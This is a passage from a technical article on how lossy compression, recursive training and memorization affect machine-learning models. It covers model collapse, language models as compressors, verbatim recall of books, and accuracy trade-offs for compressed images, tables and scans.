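where S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated the classes are, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve exceeds t. If a reduction to k dimensions preserves μ, then k simply replaces d in the formula. Every dimension without a class difference contributes only noise to the estimated means, so removing it lowers the error.

The gain can be large. For S = 4 and 100 examples per class, the formula gives an error rate of about 29 percent in 10,000 dimensions and 3 percent after a reduction to 100 dimensions. With 10,000 examples per class, the rates are 3.0 and 2.3 percent, and with unlimited data both are 2.3 percent. The reduction adds no information, so the data processing inequality still holds, but a classifier trained on few examples couldn't use all the information it had. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that enough unlabeled data can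 reveal a suitable reduction in this setting. Ordinary codecs aren't designed to find such a reduction, although developers can build compressors for prediction.

### Repeated passes

If a developer discards the originals after each pass, fits a new code to the reconstructions and again loses a quarter of the variance that is left, the variance of x after n passes is 0.75ⁿ. After five passes it is about 0.24. The slopes behave very differently in the three cases:

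| Passes | Variance of x after averaging | Slope, x averaged | Slope, noise added to x | Slope, y averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The slope for averaged x stays at 2 because an average of averages is still the average of the original values. But the scatter grows, and after five passes the unexplained variance has risen by about 3. In the noise column, each pass adds noise whose variance is a quarter of the current variance.

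Repeated compression keeps losing information only if something changes between passes, such as a crop, a resize or a lower bit rate. Once a codec has reduced the data to, say, 16 distinct values, a new code with 16 values can store them exactly.

A generative model changes the data at every pass because it produces new items. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output. They call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare items disappear early, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The main cause is that every sample is finite. An item with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only from that sample and reproduces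 its frequencies exactly, the missing item never comes back.

For a Gaussian, Shumailov and colleagues prove that repeatedly refitting the mean and variance to a fixed number of new samples eventually drives the variance to zero. The variances in the column above also shrink, but through a different and usually much faster mechanism. In refitting, the variance estimate is correct on average at each step, but that average combines a few runs with very large variances and many with small ones, so the variance shrinks in a typical run. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run would need roughly 140 generations to reach a variance of 0.24, and with a million samples, more than a million generations. Refitting also makes the mean wander, whereas averaging leaves it unchanged. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this wandering, not the vanishing variance,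 is why the fitted Gaussians move ever further from the original.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, repeatedly, each time on text generated by the previous model. Performance on real text got worse, but only slightly when they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data each time. Later models favored text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which resembles the loss of tails. They also produced some text that the first model would never generate. Averaging has no equivalent effect, because an average can't lie outside the range of the values behind it.

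### Keeping the originals

The best-known reply to these results is that nobody deletes the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data at each generation with adding the new data to the old. In a linear model with d inputs, T examples per generation and noise variance σ², the test error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

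if new data replaces old, and

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

if data accumulates. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Generation i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so its random error has an effect of 1/i² on the squared error. After five generations the multipliers are 5 and 1.46.

Their experiments mostly supported this. Small language models trained on simple stories got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but did as well as before or better when new data was added to the old. The error of variational autoencoders trained on faces still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses and accessories.

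The compression example suggests why accumulation might be less effective for lossy models. Suppose that each pass compresses a pool of the originals and all earlier reconstructions, again losing a quarter of the pool's variance, and adds a batch of the results, as large as the original dataset, to the pool. After five passes the pool's variance is 0.68, compared with 0.24 without accumulation. But it keeps falling toward zero, reaching 0.34 after 100 passes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' bound relies on random errors that partly cancel, whereas the errors from averaging always go in the same direction. A developer who can tell the originals from the copies avoids the problem by encoding the originals again.

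It is often impossible to tell which items in web data are real. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a Gaussian model that learns from a growing pool of data without knowing this. They prove that its estimates converge to the true values if each new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small. Convergence becomes very slow once more than half of each batch is generated. Halving the squared error of the mean takes 32 times as much data when 90 percent is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 percent. They also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Any share of real pictures improved its FID over the starting value, but the improvement eventually stopped when a large share was generated.

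Convergence to the truth again requires that errors have no consistent direction. If a tenth of each new batch in the compression example consists of fresh originals and the rest has lost a quarter of the pool's variance, the pool's variance settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 0.31, rather than at the originals' variance of 1. Image generators may well have errors with a consistent direction. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in diffusion models that learn from a mixture of real and generated data, and finds that truncation, which cuts the ideal process short, is enough alone to cause a progressive drift from the real distribution.

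Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the accumulation experiments, conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, because developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better. They expect some rare kinds of data to disappear, but think it is unclear how many and how quickly. The arithmetic here supports both conclusions. Keeping real data in the pool prevents the variance from collapsing quickly, but the average error can stay small even when a feature found in one item out of 100 is lost completely.

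## Is a trained model itself a lossy copy of its data?

Training can lose information even when the stored data is perfect, because a model's weights usually take up much less space than the data it learned from. Ted Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) makes a well-known comparison between such a model and a lossily compressed image. It begins with a Xerox photocopier that altered a floor plan in 2013. The plan listed the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy listed all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same.

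Chiang then imagines compressing the whole web to one percent of its size by storing statistical regularities instead of words. The compressed copy could answer questions about the web but never return an exact quotation. Its mistakes would be as readable as the wrong labels on the floor plan, so nobody could spot them without the original or other knowledge of the facts. He thinks ChatGPT is much like this, and that its false answers are compression artifacts.

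Comparing a trained model to a lossy copy works well for an ordinary web page, since the weights retain very little of its exact wording, but it fails for some widely copied texts, which large models can reproduce almost word for word.

### Prediction as lossless compression

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An arithmetic coder can use these probabilities to store a text losslessly. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 as the first word, and "cat" a probability of 1/4 after it. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and gives each possible word a stretch as long as its probability. If "the" gets the upper half, the encoder divides the range from 0.5 to 1 in the same way for the next word, and "cat" might get 0.5 to 0.625. That stretch is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 long, so three binary digits are enough to identify it. The decoder runs the same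 model and divides the range identically, so it can recover "the" and then "cat".

A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. "The" took one bit and "cat" two, while a word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take about ten. The ideal length of a whole text is

L = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Developers minimize this same sum when they train a language model, so every improvement in prediction would also shorten the compressed file.

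The decoder needs the model as well as the compressed text, and the model can be far larger than the original text. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed 1 MB of news articles with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model released about a year before the articles appeared. The compressed text took 0.80 bits per byte of original text, compared with 3.03 for the conventional compressor gzip. But the weights take up another 600 MB at one byte each. Greene estimates that the original text would have to be about 2.88 GB before the compressed text and weights together took less space than the output of zstd, a stronger conventional compressor.

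A compressor can avoid storing most of the model by training it during compression. In October 2026 Tommy He reported in *tufazip* that a transformer with 163 million parameters had reduced 1 GB of Wikipedia to 105.39 MB, including the decoder. On the same file, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives a total of 322.6 MB for gzip. The encoder starts from a 4.33 MB pretrained model, copies its two layers into twelve, and trains the result on the text while compressing it. The decoder starts from the same small model and repeats the training on the text it has recovered, so both have the same weights at every step and the file doesn't need to contain the full model. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, compression and decompression each take about a week on two B200s. Downing adds that a dozen hybrid compressors can beat this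 result, but none relies on a neural network alone.

The weights alone can't reproduce the text. Of the 105 MB, about 101 MB is the coder's output and the program, or roughly 0.8 bits for each byte of Wikipedia. Those bits identify what people actually wrote among all the text that is plausible under the model. A typical sentence of 100 bytes takes about 80 bits, so a model generating text freely would produce exactly that sentence about once in 10²⁴ attempts. A chatbot has the weights but not the coder's output, so it generates likely text instead. The same model can therefore be part of a lossless compressor or act like a very lossy one.

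### How much the weights hold

The 80 bits reflect how well the model predicted the sentence before training on it. Training on a sentence can shorten its code, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used this to measure memorization in *How much do language models memorize?* They began with random sequences, so that general knowledge couldn't help the model predict them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. They trained small transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of these sequences and added up the bits that training saved.

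The total amount stored rose with the size of the training set and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other designs give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with made-up facts. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach that level and stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorize random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter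 for a small set of weights added to a finished model, and treats this as a lower bound because longer training might store more. A model's capacity therefore varies, partly with repetition, so removing duplicates from the training data probably also reduces how much exact wording the weights retain.

Even the highest of these estimates leaves little room for the training text. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store about 3.6 GB. Its 15 trillion training tokens would take up about 4.5 TB when compressed, assuming four bytes per token and 0.6 bits per byte, the rate Greene measured on news with the larger Qwen3-14B. The weights could hold less than a thousandth of that, well below Chiang's one percent.

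Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with passages from FineWeb. This time they counted only the bits a model saved beyond those saved by a reference model trained on much more text. Memorization grew with the size of the data set until the model reached its capacity, then fell as the model began to learn patterns that many passages share. With the largest data sets, models completed passages they had trained on hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

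### Books that survive almost intact

Those passages contained no duplicates. Real training sets contain famous books and many quotations from them, and the results can be very different. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. That is high for an exact 50-token match, since it corresponds to only 10 bits, while 50 tokens of ordinary news would take about 120.

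Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But memorized passages covered about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated a nearly exact copy of the entire Harry Potter book, with some help at the chapter breaks. It had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

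Chance can't explain these results. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained, and found nothing above the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. If anything, the method misses some memorized text, because it requires an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage whose exact continuation had a probability of zero, but versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 86 percent.

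Unlike a JPEG encoder, which applies the same rounding steps to every block of a picture, a language model can retain one novel almost completely and next to nothing of another. This is a strong reason to think that the model loses detail unevenly across its training data.

The comparison also does not easily explain correct answers that aren't in the data. Chiang pointed out that the best way to compress a million worked sums is to write a calculator, which can then solve other sums. He argued that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not learned arithmetic in this way, because it got only ten percent of five-digit sums right. That evidence is out of date, since current models do such sums reliably. Chiang also proposed that the analogy would stop applying once models produced text good enough to train new models. Developers now train on a great deal of selected model output,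 although repeated training on unselected output can still erase rare items.

### What a network discards as it processes text

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue in *Learning is Forgetting* (ICLR 2026) that training is itself a form of lossy compression. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. They ran 10,000 samples of C4 through each model they tested, grouped the vectors by direction, and estimated two quantities. Complexity, I(X;Z), is how much information the vectors Z carry about the input X. Expressivity, I(Y;Z), is how much they carry about the text that follows, Y. Under their simplified bound, the ratio of expressivity to complexity can be at most 1.

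For example, "big" and "large" usually lead to similar continuations. If a model gave them very different vectors, making those vectors more alike would lower complexity and hardly affect expressivity.

Conklin and colleagues tracked these measures through the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. Expressivity rose at first. Around the time the prediction error leveled off, a long second phase began in which complexity fell and the ratio improved. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from the best ratio.

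They also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks. The average score had a correlation of 0.52 with the ratio, −0.38 with complexity, and only 0.08 with expressivity alone. Its strongest correlation, 0.76, was with how much information the vectors contained about which of two answers people prefer. This preference measure also predicted how well models follow instructions, but the ratio didn't.

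These are correlations, so improving the ratio might not improve a model. Earlier studies of smaller networks also found that whether a compression phase occurs can depend on the type of network, and that networks can generalize well without one. The vectors show what a model discards from the text it is processing, not how much of its training set someone could recover from the weights. For example, a model might treat "big" and "large" almost alike and still be able to reproduce the text of *1984*.

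The results help explain which details are likely to be lost. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin compares the training objective to a codec because it determines which errors count. During pretraining, a detail is worth keeping if it helps predict the next token. Later training on human preferences changes that standard, so a model may lose details that were useful before.

### Finding out where the loss happened

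If a model gives the wrong power for the Pokémon move Water Gun, the extractor may have deleted the table with the answer, or the model may have failed to retain an answer that was in the training text. The easiest way to find out is to look in the stored data. A search may be enough for text. For pictures, sound or latents, an experimenter can train a separate program to detect the detail, once on the originals and once on the stored versions. TokBench does a test of this kind by running text-recognition software on decoded pictures.

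If the program finds the detail in the originals but not in the stored versions, the pipeline probably removed it. A better program might still find some trace, unless originals that differ in the detail have identical stored versions. If the program finds the detail in both, the pipeline preserved it and the loss happened in training. If it fails on both, the test is inconclusive because the program may be too weak.

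Retraining the same model on higher-fidelity data, with the same number of examples and training steps, tests whether the pipeline's loss matters in practice. If the detail comes back, the pipeline caused the loss. In the experiments with web tables, for example, the model trained on resiliparse's text did much better on questions about tables than the one trained on jusText's. If nothing improves, the lost detail wasn't what limited this model, though a different model might have used it.

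An experimenter can also keep the stored data the same and train a larger model on it, or train the same model for more passes. If the detail then appears, the data contained it and the original model had lost it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B retains far more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* than the 8B version does, although both trained on Books3. The detail should be something a model can't guess, such as an arbitrary number or exact wording, because a larger model also makes better guesses.

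A larger model's failure to reproduce a book is harder to interpret. At the strictest threshold, a probability of at least 50 percent, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 0.12 percent of *Sandman Slim*, while the much smaller Pythia 12B could reproduce 0.26 percent. The book is in Books3, but Meta could have filtered it out, and a model can also fail to memorize a text it trained on.

The most informative experiment is to train a small and a large model on both the original and the compressed versions of the data. If the original data helps only the large model, the pipeline removed something useful that the small model couldn't have retained. Developers often test a pipeline only on small models because large ones cost too much to retrain, so they can mistake a damaging step for a harmless one.

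## How much can training data lose before accuracy falls?

No compression ratio is safe for every task. In published experiments, image classifiers often learned just as well from images compressed to half their file size, but a model that had to tell similar cars apart became less accurate at that size. Networks that outline structures in 3D scans tolerated a twentyfold reduction. The number of examples also matters, because a developer with limited storage has to choose between more examples and higher-quality ones.

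### One file, ten levels of detail

In 2021, Kuchnik and colleagues made an early systematic comparison using their progressive compressed records, a format that regroups the ten passes of a progressive JPEG. Each file holds many pictures (1,024 for ImageNet) and starts with all the labels, followed by the first pass of every picture, then the second pass of every picture, and so on. To train on rough pictures, a program reads from the start of the file and stops after, say, the fifth pass. It then adds an end-of-image marker to each unfinished picture so that an ordinary JPEG decoder can open it.

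One copy of the data therefore provides ten levels of detail, and the conversion itself loses nothing. Re-encoding pictures at a lower quality has a less predictable effect on their size. When Kuchnik and colleagues re-encoded a set of celebrity faces at quality 90, the set grew from 2.1 to 2.6 GiB because the artifacts of the earlier compression were hard to compress.

They trained two small networks, ResNet-18 and ShuffleNetv2, on four tasks. The first five passes take up about half of the data:

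| Training set | Task | Accuracy with the first five passes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (126,763 photographs) | Recognize 100 classes, many of them similar | About the same as with full files |
| HAM10000 (8,012 close-ups of skin) | Tell seven kinds of skin lesion apart | About the same |
| CelebA-HQ (24,000 faces) | Decide whether the person is smiling | About the same |
| Stanford Cars (8,144 photographs) | Tell 196 models of car apart | Lower |

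On the car images, a sixth pass raised ResNet-18's accuracy by about 2 points. Using only the first pass generally gave poor results, with the largest drop on the car images. Reduced and full files gave scores within half a point of each other with the larger ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, and on the object-detection set COCO.

To find out why the cars were different, Kuchnik and colleagues kept the photographs and changed the labels. The accuracy gap between low-quality and full-quality pictures shrank when the networks had to identify only the make of the car, and shrank further when they only had to classify each car as a Corvette or not. The pictures had lost the same detail each time, so the harm depended on whether the labels required that detail.

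The quality of the original files probably mattered as well. The car photographs were fairly small and their JPEG quality was not high, so they had less detail to spare than the pictures in ImageNet or HAM10000. The networks received inputs of only 224 by 224 pixels, so resizing a large photograph would have removed much of the detail in the later passes anyway.

Within one task, accuracy rose roughly in line with MSSIM, a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales. A developer can therefore use MSSIM to choose between settings for the same task, but not to predict that recognizing car models takes more detail than recognizing smiles. Kuchnik and colleagues also automated the choice during training. Their program starts with full files and later compares gradients, the directions in which the data would adjust the model. It uses the rough pictures if their gradient has a cosine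 similarity of at least 90 percent with the gradient from the full ones.

Training ran 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast with the smaller reads, and about twice as fast on average. This speedup depends on the hardware. In the main experiments, ten GPUs read from hard disks in five shared storage machines and often had to wait for data. With a fast local drive, as in Andersen and colleagues' tests, halving the files would cut training time by less than 4 percent. The accuracy results don't depend on the disks, and later work has mostly used those results to study how to fill a limited amount of storage space.

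### Better pictures or more of them

Mentzer and Montanari (2024), in *Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression*, compared deleting pictures with compressing them. They trained networks on different numbers of pictures, n, at different average file sizes, L, and tested them on the originals. The test error approximately followed

error = E* + A·n^(−α) + B·L^(−β).

E* is the error that would remain with unlimited pictures of unlimited quality. The second term is the error added by having too few pictures, and the third is the error added by compressing them. The constants depend on the task, the network and the codec, which here was JPEG XL, a modern successor to JPEG.

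For a task with 101 kinds of food, the fitted law is error = 6.7n^(−0.33) + 1,400L^(−1.06), with L in bytes and E* close to zero. Putting their file sizes into it shows the trade-off at two storage budgets:

| Budget | Pictures | Bytes per picture | Error from too few pictures | Error from compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 MB, originals | 1,133 | 42,804 | 66% | 2% | 68% |
| 48 MB, best compression | 6,838 | 7,087 | 36% | 12% | 48% |
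| 727 MB, originals | 16,989 | 42,804 | 27% | 2% | 29% |
| 727 MB, best compression | 53,697 | 13,540 | 18% | 6% | 24% |

Compression clearly lowers accuracy here, but deleting pictures to save the same space lowers it more. The advantage of compression shrinks as storage space grows, because each extra picture helps less than the one before. With 15 times as much space, the best plan is to store about eight times as many pictures, each at about twice the file size.

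Networks trained on the recommended mixtures did clearly better than networks trained on as many originals as would fit in the same space. The difference was largest for street scenes in a lossless format, where 120 MB holds 2,725 compressed pictures but only 70 originals. Other fixed compression levels usually did somewhat worse than the calculated optimum but still beat the originals, so a rough guess at the right level gives much of the gain.

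The balance depends on the task, as it did with the cars. In aerial photographs, where the networks had to find objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, halving the file size multiplies the compression term by 3.2, compared with 2.1 for food. Doubling the number of aerial pictures reduces the other term by only 6 percent, compared with 20 percent for food. Mentzer and Montanari prove that a law of this form holds in a linear model where finer detail is both weaker and less relevant to the label. This model is a reasonable description of food pictures but a poor one of a medical scan in which the diagnosis depends on a few tiny spots.

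The law also depends on more pictures being available. A hospital with only 500 scans of a rare disease can't use the space saved by compression to add a thousand more. If all the originals fit on the disk, compressing them only adds error.

### Scientific tables

The same choice arises with tables of measurements, which are often shrunk by keeping a random sample of the rows. Underwood and colleagues compared 17 methods of handling such data, including lossless compressors, rounding 64-bit numbers to 32 bits, three kinds of sampling, and several modes of the compressors SZ and ZFP, which can limit the error in each value. The tasks included predicting the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting and whether a drug will work on a tumor. They kept the models and their settings the same.

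The best lossy methods improved the compression ratio 50 to 100 times while reducing the quality of the results by 1 percent or less. Methods with an error limit usually offered the best trade-off between size and quality. Sampling was among the best options only on the tumor data, where it saved slightly more space than SZ but lost much more quality.

Compression has the advantage over sampling because it can remove digits that don't improve the model, while sampling keeps those digits in every remaining row. Suppose a column's 64-bit values span six standard deviations, and the compressor may change each value by up to 1 percent of that span. Fifty levels are then enough, so each value takes 5.6 bits, even before any further packing. If the error is spread evenly, its variance is about 0.1 percent of the column's own, so it would flatten a fitted slope by only about 0.1 percent. Saving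 the same space by sampling would mean keeping one row in 11, which makes the estimated slope 3.4 times less certain.

The error limit has to suit each column's range. If one column runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, an error of up to 5 is harmless in the second but can destroy the information in the first. Underwood and colleagues got the best results by compressing each column separately, with a limit set as a fraction of that column's range. Compressing the whole table as one block gave worse results in every configuration they tried.

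As the permitted error grew, the quality of results declined gradually with SZ, but with ZFP it hardly changed and then collapsed. ZFP saves space by dropping the least significant binary digits first, and Underwood and colleagues think the collapse comes once it has dropped all the digits that are mostly noise. Each further digit dropped doubles the typical error and so quadruples its variance. An error with 1.6 percent of a feature's variance is barely noticeable, but dropping three more digits makes its variance about equal to the feature's. The point of collapse differed between data sets and was hard to predict without running the compressor several times. A developer who finds one ZFP setting harmless therefore can't assume that the next one is. Sampling was also unpredictable, since keeping more rows sometimes gave worse results.

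The data sets were small. Those in the main accuracy comparison ranged from 14 to 518 MB and from 1,120 to 140,707 rows. Two 4 GB sets were used to measure speed, one of them made with a tool that artificially enlarges the tumor data. Small sets favor compression over sampling, because deleting rows lowers accuracy most when there are few of them. With a billion similar rows, a random tenth might be almost as good as the whole set.

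Underwood and colleagues also allowed for compression of the validation data, on which they scored the models, so their results are better evidence about a system that uses compressed data throughout than about one that trains on compressed tables and later receives precise measurements.

### Labels computed from compressed data

Compression can also corrupt the labels a model learns from, when a program calculates them from data that has already lost precision. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *The Bearable Lightness of Big Data*, tested this with a simulation of a hydrogen flame. A single moment of the simulation takes up slightly more than 100 GB, too much for many public data repositories.

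They used 60 million cells of it. A network received each cell's amounts of hydrogen, oxygen and water, along with a measure of how far fuel and air had mixed, and had to assign the cell to one of five classes: pure fuel, pure air, an unburned mixture, or one of two kinds of flame. The correct class follows from these quantities and from how quickly they change between neighboring cells.

The lossy compressor SZ compressed the data with a limit on the relative error in each cell. At a limit of 10 percent, the data shrank elevenfold, but 9.3 percent of the labels computed from it were wrong. At 40 percent, 19.9 percent of the labels were wrong. The main weakness is that limiting the error in each cell doesn't guarantee accurate differences between neighboring cells.

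Chung and colleagues then trained networks in two ways and tested both on uncompressed data. With compressed inputs and labels from the original data, average accuracy stayed near its starting value of 87 percent up to an error limit of 20 percent, or thirteenfold compression. With labels computed from the compressed data, accuracy held only up to an error limit of 10 percent.

A network can learn from labels of which 9.3 percent are wrong without getting noticeably worse, because the wrong labels at that level look like scattered noise, and a network that fits the general pattern can average much of it out. It can't do this when errors consistently affect one class. Beyond a 20 percent limit, accuracy on pure fuel fell abruptly to zero, while the network still did reasonably well on the flames. An average over five classes can hide much of such a failure.

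If the scientists who run a simulation know in advance which labels a model will need, they can compute the labels from the full data and store them losslessly next to the compressed inputs. This takes little space, because labels with five classes need less than three bits per cell. It doesn't help a later user of the archive who wants to predict something the scientists didn't anticipate.

### Training on one version and using another

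A model can also fail because its training data was compressed differently from the data it is used on. This train-test mismatch can occur even if both versions contain everything the task requires. For example, a classifier trained on studio photographs may later receive pictures compressed by a messaging app. To separate the effect of mismatch from that of lost information, an experimenter has to train a model on each version and test each model on both.

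*Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images* did this for programs that distinguish real photographs from pictures made by GANs, an older kind of image generator. The 2020 paper gives the following accuracies, in percent, for JPEG quality settings of 75, 85 and 90 and for no compression:

| Tested on | Trained on 75 | Trained on 85 | Trained on 90 | Trained on uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
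| 75 | 77.4 | 74.5 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| 85 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 72.1 |
| 90 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| Uncompressed | 92.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

In every row, the best model is the one trained at the same setting as the test pictures. The model trained on uncompressed pictures drops from 97.0 to 66.1 percent accuracy when tested on pictures of quality 75, a loss of about 31 points. Training at quality 75 recovers the 11 points that were due to the mismatch between training and test pictures. The other 20 points are lost even with matched training, most likely because JPEG erased much of the faint evidence that a picture came from a GAN.

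Accuracy falls less when a model is trained on compressed pictures and tested on uncompressed ones than in the reverse case. The model trained at quality 75 scores 92.0 percent on uncompressed pictures, only 5 points below the best model and far above its score on pictures compressed at quality 75. A network trained on uncompressed pictures can come to depend on fine detail and fail when compression removes it, whereas a network trained on compressed pictures has learned without that detail.

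Mentzer and Montanari found a similar pattern when they trained and tested networks at the same six compression levels. The networks usually did best when the training and testing levels matched. For food, street scenes and aerial photographs alike, accuracy fell most when networks trained on lightly compressed pictures were tested on heavily compressed ones.

A model can be trained on a mixture of compression levels, but the mixture has to cover the kinds of pictures it will be used on. In *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020), networks trained further on JPEGs of random quality between 10 and 90 did better on compressed pictures but worse on uncompressed ones, which the further training had not included. Mentzer and Montanari varied the compression level from picture to picture, using no more space in total than if every picture had been compressed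 equally. For food pictures, this gave slightly but consistently better results when the models were tested on the originals, while the results for street scenes were erratic.

Medical scans can be compressed far more before accuracy falls. *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024) trained separate copies of U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in scans, on original scans and on scans compressed at different rates. On all four data sets, the quality of the outlines was stable up to a compression of about 20 to 1, then fell rapidly. Training on compressed scans and testing on uncompressed ones, or the reverse, made no visible difference.

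The contrast with the GAN detector makes sense because a large structure has thousands of points along its edge, and a network can place the outline correctly even if many of them are blurred. The 20-to-1 figure is therefore good evidence about outlining. It is weak evidence about screening, which can require finding lesions only a few pixels wide, because several of these could vanish without changing the average score for outlines.

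A compression ratio also depends on what counts as the original. Høibø, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images*, studied scans of tissue samples, which can be 200,000 by 100,000 pixels and more than 55 GB uncompressed. Laboratories usually store them as JPEGs of around 5 GB, so a model trained on "original" slides has already learned from data compressed about tenfold. The best neural codecs in the study saved another 35 to 40 percent on patches of tissue, with an average SSIM above 0.95. The team did not train a diagnostic model on the compressed patches, so the study can't show whether the extra compression is safe for that purpose. Deleting image tiles that contain only bare glass is easier to justify, because no tissue is lost if the program identifies the glass correctly. This reduced a slide's file size by between 6 and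 62 percent.

### Replacing a data set with a tiny one

Dataset distillation replaces the original data with a small set of artificial examples, chosen so that a model trained on them behaves as much as possible like one trained on the full data. In a typical version for images, a program trains a network on the artificial pictures and measures its error on real ones. The program then works backward through the training steps to find how each artificial pixel affected that error, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it. The resulting pictures needn't be recognizable.

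Working backward through many training steps takes a lot of memory and can be unstable, so distillation is hardest for large images and large data sets. The artificial examples can also suit one type of network better than another. A simpler alternative is a coreset, a small selection of real items that represents the rest. One common method, K-center, selects items so that no other item is very far from the nearest selected one.

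Unlike distillation, the method that Shoshani, Gabay and Hoshen (2026) propose in *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* sends labels instead of pictures. The receiver must already hold a large collection of unlabeled pictures, and the sender labels only some of them. They suggest uses such as underwater vehicles, whose acoustic links may carry only 5 kilobits a second. At that speed, 1 GB would take more than two weeks to arrive.

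The sender first trains a network, the teacher, on the real data set, say photographs of 200 bird species. The teacher then labels all 14.2 million pictures in ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet that the receiver also has. Most of these pictures don't show birds, so the sender keeps only those with the lowest energy,

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

where fⱼ(x) is the teacher's score for species j. The energy is low when at least one species gets a high score. The sender transmits the positions and labels of the selected pictures, and the receiver trains its own network, the student, on them.

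If the sender keeps a share p of n pictures and there are k classes, a simple code takes n(1 + p log₂ k) bits. Keeping 1 percent of the pictures with 64 classes takes about 1.9 MB, nearly all of it for the bit that marks each picture as kept or dropped. Storing the gaps between kept pictures instead and compressing the result losslessly shrinks the messages to between 85 and 206 KB, or roughly one byte per kept picture.

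The accuracies below are the best that Shoshani and colleagues obtained with 1 percent of the pictures. For comparison, the last column shows students trained on 500 randomly chosen real pictures, which took up about 1.8 MB as heavily compressed JPEGs:

| Task | Teacher | Student, labels only | Student, 500 real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 99.0% | 97.5% | 34.2% |
| Bird species | 97.7% | 82.5% | 9.7% |
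| Food | 90.0% | 75.5% | 10.3% |
| Aircraft models | 86.5% | 53.6% | 4.6% |
| Types of scene | 55.5% | 31.6% | 3.2% |

The gap between teacher and student isn't entirely due to the missing data, because the student was also a smaller and older type of network. Shoshani and colleagues list published results for four tasks. Distillation did worse than the labels on three of them and slightly better on food, at 77.6 percent.

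Selecting pictures by energy alone can remove entire classes, because the teacher is more confident about some classes than others. On a set of satellite and aerial views with 45 classes, reserving part of the message for the weaker classes raised accuracy from 58.2 to 75.7 percent. Sending more labels doesn't always help. With labels for all 14.2 million pictures, accuracy on the same task was only 31.0 percent, because most of the pictures didn't show the landscape they were labeled as.

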